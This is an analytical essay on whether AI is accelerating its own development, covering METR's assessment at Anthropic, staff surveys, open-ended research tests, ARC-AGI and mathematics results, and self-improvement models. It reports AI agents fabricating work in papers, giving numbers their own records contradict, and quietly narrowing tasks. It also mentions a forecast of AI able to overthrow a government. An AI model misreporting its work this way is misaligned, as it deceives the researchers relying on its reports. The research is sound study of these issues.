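From August 12 to October 29, 2026, Anthropic let METR study its internal records, which might show why its models began to improve faster in late 2025. Public benchmark scores can't show this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence so far on whether AI is speeding up its own development.

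### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's estimate took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. The data included scores for unreleased models, which METR did not test itself. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data.

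METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8). According to METR, Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025 (reported in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

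The true uncertainty is larger than that interval, which covers only the uncertainty in each model's score (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). An index that combines many benchmarks also requires an assumption about how the difficulty of their tasks is distributed. Suppose the previous model solved half the tasks in a benchmark and a new one solves nearly all of them. That is a large gain in ability if the tasks range widely in difficulty, but a small one if they are about equally hard. Under other assumptions, most of which fit the data about as well, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

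The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says this may be because the index understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the earlier scores were too low, the real speed-up is smaller than 1.9. The later pace would also look exceptional if Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, as one would expect if it was catching up with OpenAI on reinforcement learning.

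The unreleased models are evidence for a lasting change in pace. Without them, the scores could reflect a single jump in spring 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, with the same pace before and after it. Mowshowitz notes that including the unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and rules out that explanation.

METR also considered evidence that it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, whose results a program or a language model can grade. Mowshowitz writes that METR's staff had not expected a substantial speed-up, so their expectations probably don't explain the result.

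### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

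METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, describes this estimate as tentative and adds that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If AI supplied 80 percent of the increase from 1 to 1.9, then AI alone would have raised the pace to

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

times its earlier level. Starting from the estimate of 1.4 for all developers, the same share gives only 1.3. Both results are probably too high as averages for the year, because the 80 percent applies to October 2026, when AI was helping most.

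Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview also suggests that the cause of the acceleration changed during the year. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company as writing that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". Anthropic had interviewed the people involved but kept the details secret. Epoch AI had traced an earlier acceleration, in three of four measures of AI ability, to reasoning models. METR therefore needed evidence other than scores to reach its 80 percent figure.

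Outsiders can't examine that evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. It said this information could help other developers move faster. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion.

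Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticized redactions.

One reason to trust METR is that it is willing to contradict Anthropic. In a public document in August 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but still less than twofold. METR read a private version of the document and calculated that one of its leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, according to Brinsa. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

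Anthropic's safety policy also defines a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company meets it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that the company already has.

### Why code and surveys give higher figures

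Other measures of speed at Anthropic give much larger numbers than METR's.

| Measure | Period | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 | 8 times |
| Research staff's estimate of their own output, compared with having no AI | March 2026 | 4 times |
| Staff's estimate of their own speed with the best internal model | October 2026 | 12 times |
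| Rise in benchmark scores, compared with the earlier pace | Year to October 2026 | 1.9 times |

Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. AI also makes it practical to do work that would not have justified an engineer's time before. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would probably not have assigned anyone to it for that long, so the fixes were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's usual work.

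Code can also pass its tests without being good enough to use. A study listed in METR's *Notes* found that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass SWE-bench's tests. Anthropic counts only code it has accepted, which avoids part of this problem. The figure still supports a real speed-up. In another of the notes, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise in code implies that coding agents have made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

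Another weakness of surveys is that people can misjudge how much time AI saves them. In 2025, METR ran a randomized controlled trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, with AI tools for some tasks and without them for others. They took 19 percent longer with AI, but afterwards they believed it had saved them about 20 percent of their time.

The tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, so the trial doesn't show how much AI helps now. But people may still be poor judges of their own speed. The developers underestimated how long they took by a factor of 119/80, or about 1.5. Correcting Anthropic's fourfold estimate by the same factor would reduce it to 2.7, although the size of the error may well have changed.

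Anthropic had already used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) reviewed the report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the model posed very little risk, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests.

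The March survey was larger, covering 130 people across Anthropic's research teams. Respondents estimated how much greater their output was with Mythos Preview than it would have been without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. This restriction excludes extra work like the 800 fixes, but "output" is still ambiguous, because a researcher who runs four times as many experiments has not necessarily learned four times as much. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to define "speed-up" precisely and suggests that an outside organization run the surveys.

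The 12-fold estimate comes from informal Slack polls in which employees voted with emoji, which METR considers very loose evidence. Cotra notes that it is close to the tenfold gain in labour implied by a doubling of the overall pace of progress. That agreement is encouraging, but both figures could be far off. Even if the 12-fold figure is accurate, overall progress may be only twice as fast, because experiments still have to wait for training runs.

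### How much research AI now leads

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People supervised the work Claude led, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude had led.

The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads is rising fast, but Claude may have taken over the easiest work first. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads most of the company's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. This can happen only if the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the work Claude already leads.

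The share of OpenAI's research compute used by its coding agents rose a hundredfold, but this is even harder to interpret. A share can't exceed 100 percent, so it must have started at 1 percent or less, and a small starting point makes any increase look large. The figure also measures how much compute the agents use, so it would be the same if they had discovered nothing.

Some of Anthropic's tests measure results more directly. Before each release, the company asks the new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. AI has therefore improved quickly at optimizing code when the goal is fixed, but Anthropic can't necessarily train its large models 52 times as fast, because its engineers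 have already heavily optimized the programs that train them.

In another experiment, which left more of the work to Claude, a group of Claude agents had to find ways for a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 percent meant the stronger model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100 percent meant it did as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23 percent in about a week. The agents reached 97 percent after a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute. They proposed and designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells.

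To test research judgement, Anthropic found 129 moments when its researchers had taken a detour while working on an open-ended problem. It showed Claude only what had happened up to each moment and asked it to suggest the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether Claude's next step or the researcher's was better. Opus 4.5 won 51 percent of these comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026.

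Anthropic deliberately chose moments when people had made a poor decision, so winning more than half of the comparisons doesn't show that Claude is a better researcher than the company's staff. The increase from older to newer models is more informative, because every model faced the same moments. But with 129 cases, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points, and the judge might have preferred newer models' suggestions for reasons other than quality. Choosing a good next step is also a smaller decision than choosing a research programme.

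### Tests of open-ended research

None of those tests asked AI to take a research question, decide what would answer it, and produce a result that experts would accept. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) does this with what it calls shadow evaluations. The study used two AI papers that were under review for NeurIPS, a leading conference, but not yet public. It gave an agent each paper's research question without the paper. The researchers who wrote the original paper, and had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers would.

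The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8. For each question it had six days, $3,000 for model usage, additional money for GPUs, and full web access. It did all the engineering without human help. But the authors clearly rejected both papers, giving one an overall score of 2 out of 6 and the other a 1.

The agent had more trouble carrying out research than coming up with ideas. It understood the questions and proposed directions similar to those the authors had taken. But it tested these ideas on small datasets that it had invented or picked by hand, and dropped them when the results were negative. It abandoned its most ambitious goals within the first ten hours of each six-day project and never fundamentally changed its approach after that. It presented the negative results as findings, although the experiments were too small to support them.

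The agent asked other AI systems to review its drafts, and they never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds of revision. They raised many of the same problems as the human reviewers, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats to its existing findings when it should have designed better experiments. Both projects ended with time left and more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. To check whether the software that ran the agent was at fault, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own coding program, and nearly all the same failures appeared. Both companies have since released stronger models, and the researchers plan to test some of them on more papers.

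A larger test from October 2026, *Into the Unknown*, includes newer models. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, to suggest a follow-up to one of their papers and list the conditions it would have to meet. The 15 problems came from fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics and required only computer work. Nine agents were given the conditions and no time limit, and each wrote 15 papers. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions.

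Worse, 114 of the papers failed an honesty check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that its own records contradicted. Eleven of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed, as did six of GPT-5.6 Sol's and four of Claude Opus 5.5's. None of the other six agents' papers passed. GPT-6 Astra also graded the papers, which might have favoured its own. The standard was strict too, since a single failed condition was enough to reject a paper, and some papers by human scientists might also have failed.

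Lee and colleagues noticed some of the same habits as in the shadow evaluations. Agents checked their own work too leniently, rarely abandoned a failing approach, and made the task smaller without saying so. This explains how agents could do so well on the supervision problem at Anthropic and so badly here. That problem had a score that immediately showed whether an idea had worked. Without one, agents had to judge their own progress, and they often judged it badly.

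These failures are consistent with METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic. METR measured what people and AI achieve together, with experienced researchers choosing the questions and rejecting bad results, while the shadow evaluations tested what happens when researchers hand a whole project to AI. METR also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

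### Whether discoveries have sped up

If AI makes research much faster, discoveries should eventually come faster too. For METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush collected public records of discoveries in three fields and looked for a change around January 2026.

The clearest change was in computer security. The developers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, reported nine vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, went from six in 2025 to 39 by early August 2026. But in the first half of 2026, the total number of published vulnerabilities rose 45 percent from the previous six months, while the number known to have been used in attacks rose only 10 percent. Some attacks come to light much later, so the gap may narrow.

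Mathematics had probably accelerated too. AI had helped solve three problems from well-known lists in 2026, and the number of new combinatorics papers had doubled between January and July. METR called this evidence weak because such lists are short and a count of papers doesn't measure their value. The evidence became much stronger in November, when, according to Understanding AI, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude.

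The third field, algorithms, is the closest to AI research, and METR found no clear acceleration in any of its seven records. One record tracks the chess program Stockfish, and outside testers run every development version on the same machine against the same opponent. Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013, with no change in the rate. Only one improvement is credited to a language model, and it made the program 0.6 percent faster. In the contest to train NanoGPT quickly, five improvements came from AI, but they account for a small share of the total. AI also set the speed record for training a small image classifier, cutting the previous time of 2.59 seconds by about 23 percent, but people had made improvements of that size before.

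METR found this puzzling, since AI companies keep announcing efficiency gains that their models have found. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had run a training process that made text generation over 15 percent more efficient.

The most likely explanation is secrecy. Companies have good reason to keep better training methods to themselves, and Anthropic has restricted how much the public version of Claude Fable 5 helps with developing large AI models, so volunteers in public contests may have weaker AI help than Anthropic's own staff. Part of the gain may also come from better training data or reinforcement learning tasks, which would raise benchmark scores without appearing in any of METR's seven records. The records end in August, when AI's contribution at Anthropic was probably still growing.

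But there may be less left for AI to find in old, heavily studied problems. Frontier AI research is younger, so this wouldn't prevent AI from speeding it up today. It would matter later, as the easy improvements to AI run out.

### A faster pace or an accelerating one

Together, the measurements make it likely that AI has sped up research at Anthropic, probably by less than a factor of two overall. They don't yet show whether this gain compounds. AI might have raised the pace once, to a level where it will stay, or each better model might raise it again.

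METR compared one rate before October 2025 with one rate after it. Two rates can show that progress got faster, but not that it is still getting faster. Suppose progress is now twice as fast as it used to be, and measure it in years at the old pace. If the pace stays where it is, the next year will bring two old years' worth of progress. If the pace instead keeps doubling every year, the progress made after *n* years will be

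2 × (2ⁿ − 1) / ln 2

which is 2.9 old years after one year and 8.7 after two. A constant pace would bring four in two years. METR's interval for the past year ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so even a full year of similar data might not separate a pace that has stopped rising from one that keeps doubling. Two years probably would.

There are already some signs of compounding. Claude's share of the research work has grown quickly, and within about a year AI seems to have replaced human research as the main cause of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence depends on these signs continuing.

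However, Anthropic kept adding staff and chips throughout this period. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speedup, but did not show that progress could have sped up with no growth in compute at all. At least one researcher thought hiring mattered more than AI. So the doubled pace is not self-sustaining acceleration, even if AI caused most of it.

A better test would measure how much each new model adds to research effort when staff and experimental compute stay the same. Anthropic could give some teams the newest model and others the previous one for a few months, then compare the useful improvements each group finds. If the gain stayed above the roughly 15 percent per ECI point that the software loop needs, that would be direct evidence of compounding. The staff surveys can't replace such a trial because respondents compare today's AI with having none.

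## What the record shows about the limits of the current framework

If today's methods have a limit, faster research will only help AI reach it sooner. Critics who expect a limit have often pointed to tests that AI was failing, and AI has since passed several of them.

| Test | What it measures | Early score | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Inferring a rule from a few examples | 3% (2025) | 95.8% (November 2026) |
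| ARC-AGI-3 | Working out an unfamiliar game | 0.5% (March 2026) | 70.3% or 100%, depending on the setup (November 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solving research-level mathematics problems | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |

### Puzzles and games

Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule varies by puzzle, so memorized answers help little, and Chollet did not expect larger pretrained models to do well.

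The early scores supported him. GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 scored 0 percent, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did little better. The Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* cited its result as evidence against AGI arriving very soon. By December 2025 the best commercial model had reached 37.6 percent, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. ARC Prize lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5 percent in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 at 95.8 percent in November.

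Part of this rise may come from practice on similar puzzles. A model can write new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the correct ones, millions of times. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the next test, argues that this has happened, whether or not companies intended it. For example, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used ARC's number codes for colours, although its instructions neither mentioned ARC nor explained the codes.

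ARC-AGI-3 makes this kind of preparation harder. The player gets a small turn-based game on a 64-by-64 grid, and nobody explains the goal or the controls. The private games deliberately differ from the public ones. The score for each completed level depends on how many actions the AI took compared with people who were also new to the game:

*score* = (*human actions* / *AI actions*)²

An AI that takes twice as many actions as people scores only 25 percent. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the total, so an AI that matched people on the first level of every such game and then got stuck would score 6.7 percent. The best model in March 2026 scored 0.5 percent, so it struggled even with the introductory levels.

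That month, the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) took AI's poor results on interactive tests as a sign of "fundamental gaps in adaptive exploration capabilities". In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent on ARC-AGI-3. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard setup and 99.9 percent in one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 and 100 percent, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

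The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, it carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses older material when the record gets too long. In July's dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had complained that the official test threw away the model's reasoning after every move. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives this as the reason for the model's score of 7.8 percent. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* argues that commercial developers would use the adapted setup's features anyway. ARC Prize replied that a common setup makes comparisons between companies fair.

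Both positions are reasonable, but the higher score better reflects what the current framework can do, because the added memory contains no advice about the games. Such advice can badly distort results. With a setup that researchers had built around a few public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. The scores still can't rule out that OpenAI trained its model on games resembling ARC-AGI-3.

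GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 percent of levels, although ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even after it learned to finish the games. The run that scored 99.9 percent cost almost $19,000, or about $340 a game if it covered all 55 games in the test set, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per game they attempted.

Chollet was right that pretraining would not be enough. In March 2026, models that don't reason before answering still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1, the original 2019 test. But the models that now pass ARC-AGI-3 were built within the current framework, which includes reinforcement learning and tools, so the low ARC-AGI-3 scores of early 2026 did not show a limit of that framework.

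OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thinks the company has reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). ARC Prize disagrees because its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* quotes ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop as saying that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

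The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is impatient with people who keep moving the goalposts for AI. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that 20 years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic would be when AI solved major mathematics problems. His complaint applies to anyone who treated a low score on ARC-AGI-3 as proof of a fundamental limit and now treats a high one as irrelevant. It doesn't apply to ARC Prize, which said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

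### Mathematics

FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, solving the last problem that no AI had solved before. It also reports that Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared the tier saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* states that the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems.

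Open problems are a harder test because they have no known solutions that could have leaked into the training data. In 2026, an OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Then, on November 20, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. This 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers is perhaps the most famous problem in mathematics.

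The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Michael Rubinstein's checks confirmed both the original and a 76,000-line version posted five days later (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

Marcus's concern about errors that build up over many steps ought to apply here more than anywhere. If each line had a one in a million chance of containing a mistake, the probability of getting all 17 million right would be

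0.999999^17,000,000 ≈ e^(−17) ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁸

or about one in 24 million. With Lean to catch the mistakes, this did not matter. Marcus could fairly claim some credit, because Lean is exactly the kind of program that applies explicit rules to symbols. But companies could add it to the networks they already had, so it did not require a new framework.

The proof is weaker evidence against Sutton and Zahavy, because their doubts were never about deduction. Alpöge also guided the approach until near the end, when "Claude far outpaced me", as Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Claude therefore did not choose the problem or work out the whole approach by itself.

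*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) quotes an essay by Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or discover profound new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without these abilities, and that AI research needs them less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand concepts and value a proof partly for the theory it inspires, while AI companies mostly want methods that work, even if no one can explain them.

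Patel's example is the transformer. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, because researchers were already using its central mechanism, attention, which lets a network combine information from distant parts of a text. If so, AI might find the next framework by combining existing ideas, without anything like Einstein's intuitive jump. It is easier to see in hindsight which ideas belonged together, but thousands of AIs doing research could try many combinations that people never had time for.

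### Learning on the job and from few examples

Sutton's objection that a model's weights don't change after release has held up better, though researchers have made some progress. In 2024, competitors reached 53.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 with test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights on examples from the task before the model answers. The winners of the 2025 competition used the same technique to score 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2 with a small model of four billion weights. So transformers can learn by changing their weights while in use, but these puzzles are short and have definite answers. To learn a job this way, a model would have to accumulate changes for months without losing older skills.

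Commercial models mostly keep what they learn outside their weights, as notes or stored reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 when it kept only its own notes and 99.9 percent when it kept its full reasoning. In a game that lasts a few hundred moves, a good memory can therefore do much of what Sutton wants from changing weights. But the model did much worse with notes alone, and it would have to rely on them in a project too long for it to keep all its reasoning.

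One advantage of notes is that models can share them. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, reports that a cheaper model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 96.42 percent after reading manuals that a GPT-5.6 agent had written. Bedi's company makes software for agents, and ARC Prize considers the easier public games an invalid measure of progress towards AGI. A high score with a manual also doesn't show that a model can learn the next game without one.

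Patel accepts that current models lack basic learning abilities. He says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. A human editor would learn his preferences from months of small corrections.

The evidence on learning from few examples is mixed. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) argues that language models remain far behind people because they store vast numbers of special cases, while people form compact abstractions. Patel says people master unfamiliar video games much faster than AI. But on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many actions per level as people, and it wrote down the games' rules in its own compact notation.

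These findings are compatible because they measure different things. ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions taken during the game, not the trillions of tokens the model read beforehand. Its games are also much simpler than most commercial ones. After an enormous amount of training, an AI can learn a small new game quickly and still need far more examples than a person to learn something its training did not prepare it for.

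The ARC-AGI-3 paper states this limit more precisely. It says reasoning models can automate a field only if their pretraining covered it well and if something can tell them exactly whether an answer is correct. The first condition now looks too strict. The ARC-AGI-3 games require only basic notions such as objects, geometry and gravity, and GPT-6 Astra learned to play them without such coverage, unless OpenAI trained it on similar games. The second condition fits the evidence better, since all the successes described above involve a score, a winning position or a proof checker.

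Companies can make up for slow learning with more data, but they may run short of text. Language models will use up the available high-quality, human-written public text between 2026 and 2032, according to an estimate in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Companies can generate practice tasks instead, but this works best when a program can check the answers. A shortage of text would therefore push training further towards the work that AI already does best.

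### When nobody can quickly check the result

The shadow evaluations and the follow-up papers for national laboratory scientists are the best evidence that AI still struggles on tasks without a clear score. Smaller studies give mixed evidence about which part of research is hardest for AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which experts rated AI's research ideas highly compared with people's, and a 2026 study in which four attempts at autonomous research showed weaknesses in both judgement and execution.

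A reader named Cindy Wu argued in reply to Patel's essay that before AI can improve a score, somebody has to choose one that reflects what people want and that the AI can't raise by cheating. Wu considers choosing that score most of the work of building AGI.

Patel replied by naming several measures: how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how fast it masters a new video game, and whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. The first is quick and cheap to test but is a poor measure of ability on long projects. The other two are much closer to the abilities critics consider missing, but researchers would have to train a new model to see whether a change in method had helped. The slower and more expensive each test is, the less AI gains from being able to try thousands of ideas.

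### Narrow and broad abilities

Cunningham and colleagues show what could happen if AI keeps improving mainly at tasks that are easy to check. They divide its abilities into narrow ones, which help AI improve its own algorithms, and broad ones, which make it useful in the rest of the economy. The software loop needs only the narrow ones, so *u* and *s* in its condition for self-sustaining acceleration now refer to narrow ability alone. AI could therefore keep getting better at AI research while remaining a poor video editor.

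Broad ability accelerates only if it also keeps benefiting from more efficient algorithms. Let *v* be the percentage change in that benefit when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 percent. The condition for broad ability adds *v* to the earlier sum:

φ + λ × *u* × *s* + *v* > 1

If the benefit stays the same, *v* is zero and both kinds of ability accelerate together. If it shrinks, *v* is negative.

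If φ + λ × *u* × *s* is 1.3 and *v* is −0.5, the sum for broad ability is only 0.8. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 19 percent less time than the last but adds 29 percent less broad ability. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year and adds 10 points on some scale of broad ability.

| Doubling of efficiency | Time it takes | Broad ability gained | Gain per year at that pace |
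|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 10 points | 10 points |
| Second | 9.7 months | 7.1 points | 8.7 points |
| Third | 7.9 months | 5 points | 7.6 points |
| Fourth | 6.4 months | 3.5 points | 6.6 points |
| Fifth | 5.2 months | 2.5 points | 5.7 points |

If this continued, efficiency would become infinite after a little over five years, but broad ability would never rise more than about 34 points above its starting level. Algorithmic efficiency would have exploded, by the strict economic definition, without AI becoming superintelligent.

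Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration limited to narrow abilities is more likely in the near term than one that includes broad abilities. They expect it in software, games, mathematics and perhaps computational chemistry, with slow progress in less self-contained work. The 2026 results in mathematics and on ARC-AGI-3 fit this prediction, but they would also fit an acceleration that reaches easy-to-check tasks first and other tasks soon after.

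Past gains have spread across tasks at least partly. Patel points out that GPT-6 does nearly everything better than GPT-3, even though both are narrow compared with people. He expects automated research to produce as much progress in a single year as separates the two models. But the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 also relied on much more computing power and data, while the software loop would have to improve as wide a range of abilities through better algorithms alone.

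Skill at one kind of reasoning does not always carry over to another. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 had nearly solved ARC-AGI-2 but scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3, partly because of the test setup. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3.

The clearest spillover would occur if AI, while improving a narrow score, found a method that also let it learn unfamiliar work. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this could be an algorithm that learns from few examples and updates a model's weights during deployment. A company could look for weaker signs by giving one copy of a model extra reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, then comparing it with an unchanged copy on work without a checker. If the first copy wrote better research papers or learned an office job faster, narrow training would have produced broad ability, but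 a higher score on another programming test would not be enough to show this.

### How expert opinion has moved

In early 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked researchers whether scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. About three quarters thought it unlikely or very unlikely. At the time, the best models could solve almost none of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The question is also ambiguous, since some respondents may have counted reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning as a current approach, while others may have considered only larger pretrained models.

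Later that year, METR asked about the pace of progress instead. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts gave a median 20 percent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, while superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, gave 8 percent. A respondent could expect fast growth and still think a new framework was necessary.

The most striking shifts since then have been in individuals' forecasts. Early in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was the speed of progress in mathematics, where models could not reliably add four-digit numbers as recently as 2023.

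Patel argued for a year and a half that AI is less useful because it learns poorly on the job, and he has not withdrawn that argument. But he now believes that AI can automate AI research before it can learn well on the job, and then use the faster research to gain that ability. His change of view is therefore stronger evidence that progress on well-defined problems surprised a sceptic than that AI's other weaknesses have gone away.

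Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, goes further and gives a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if development does not slow down, according to Patel's summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so well-informed people still differ by more than a decade. A few public forecasters are also no substitute for a new survey of researchers, since people who have changed their minds have more reason to write about it.

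### Routes beyond human level

Genewein and colleagues describe four ways AI might get from AGI to superintelligence. Developers could scale up AGI, find a new paradigm, or connect many agents into a collective that outperforms human organizations. AI could also improve itself recursively. Several of these could happen at once. For example, a collective of agents might discover a new paradigm, which developers could then scale up.

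LeCun and Sutton think a new paradigm is needed even to reach AGI, the starting point of all four routes. Genewein and colleagues leave that possibility open. They think AI might keep advancing at its recent pace until at least the end of the decade, but that the current paradigm might equally reach its limits by then. They also expect any faster-than-exponential growth to level off at some point, though nobody knows where.

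A plateau would not stop existing abilities from getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall by a factor of four each year. A task that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

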